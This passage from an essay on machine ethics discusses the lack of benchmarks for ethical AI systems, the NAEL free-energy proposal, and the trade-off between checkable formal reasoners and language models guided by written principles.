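By 2020, machine ethics had many prototypes but few ways to compare them. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and classified systems by their ethical theory, their technology, and whether they learned their ethics or followed principles supplied by designers. Stenseke cites their survey for the lack of systematic evaluation tools. There were no general or domain-specific benchmarks, and researchers tested each system under its own experimental conditions, so it was unclear how well the results would apply to other situations.

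Some later researchers, including Dargasz, Horner and colleagues, and Du and Chen, have reported more measurements. Their tests are more informative than a single worked dilemma, but they measure different skills on different tasks. Du and Chen's test is closer to a common benchmark because it applied several methods to the same fixed logs, but it measured how well the methods identified the agent responsible for a failure, not how well they chose a permissible action.

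Other proposals offer an illustration but no results. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, criticise fixed moral rules and propose an agent that adapts by minimising "expected free energy" for everyone affected. This is roughly a measure of how uncertain the agent's future observations are likely to be and how far they are likely to differ from its expectations. In their example, an agent divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. It can give the communities 70 and 30 per cent and the sanctuary nothing, or give each community 40 per cent and the sanctuary 20 per cent. Lerma and Peñaloza state that the agent will choose the second division if that division has the lower expected free energy, but they do not calculate either value.

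The example also leaves the role of duties unclear. As the design is described, a logical module first excludes actions that violate ethical principles. In the water example, however, the agent may choose the second division even if it conflicts with short-term obligations. A test with numbers would have had to specify whether the module excludes that division or the agent can still choose it.

Stenseke doubts that a general benchmark for machine ethics is possible, because a good decision by a classroom robot has little in common with a good decision in fast traffic. He is more optimistic about benchmarks for particular domains. Even these need agreed answers, and Müller counts something as a problem for AI ethics only if we do not readily know what is right. By that standard, a benchmark of agreed cases can reveal clear mistakes but not whether a machine handles ethically difficult cases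 well.

### Principles in ordinary language

Developers of language models now mostly guide them with written principles instead of formal rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, but it kept firm boundaries.

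This is a partial concession to the particularist's point that no list of instructions covers every case, but it also means losing inferences that someone else can check. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives a simple example. A formal reasoner rejects a plan that includes a lie, and an explanation program identifies a single fact, that lying is bad, as both a sufficient and a necessary reason for the verdict. A developer who doubts the explanation can change that fact and run the reasoner again.

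A language model given the written principle "be honest" might reject the same plan, but no rule of inference connects the principle to the answer, and any reason the model gives may be unrelated to how it reached the decision. When a verdict is wrong, a developer cannot trace it to a mistaken premise, as Dennis and Fisher did when they traced the house's failure to evacuate to the value of the lights. No one can check every possible case either, so developers have to rely on samples of the model's behaviour.

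A language model can respond to facts that nobody listed in advance. Asked about compulsory vaccination, it may mention allergies and suggest an exemption, even if no programmer created a variable for allergies. A formal reasoner without that variable can do neither, and its proofs cover only the facts its designers encoded. Designers can list most of the relevant facts for an aircraft with four possible landing sites, and so keep the proof, but they cannot do this for an assistant that has to answer whatever its users ask.
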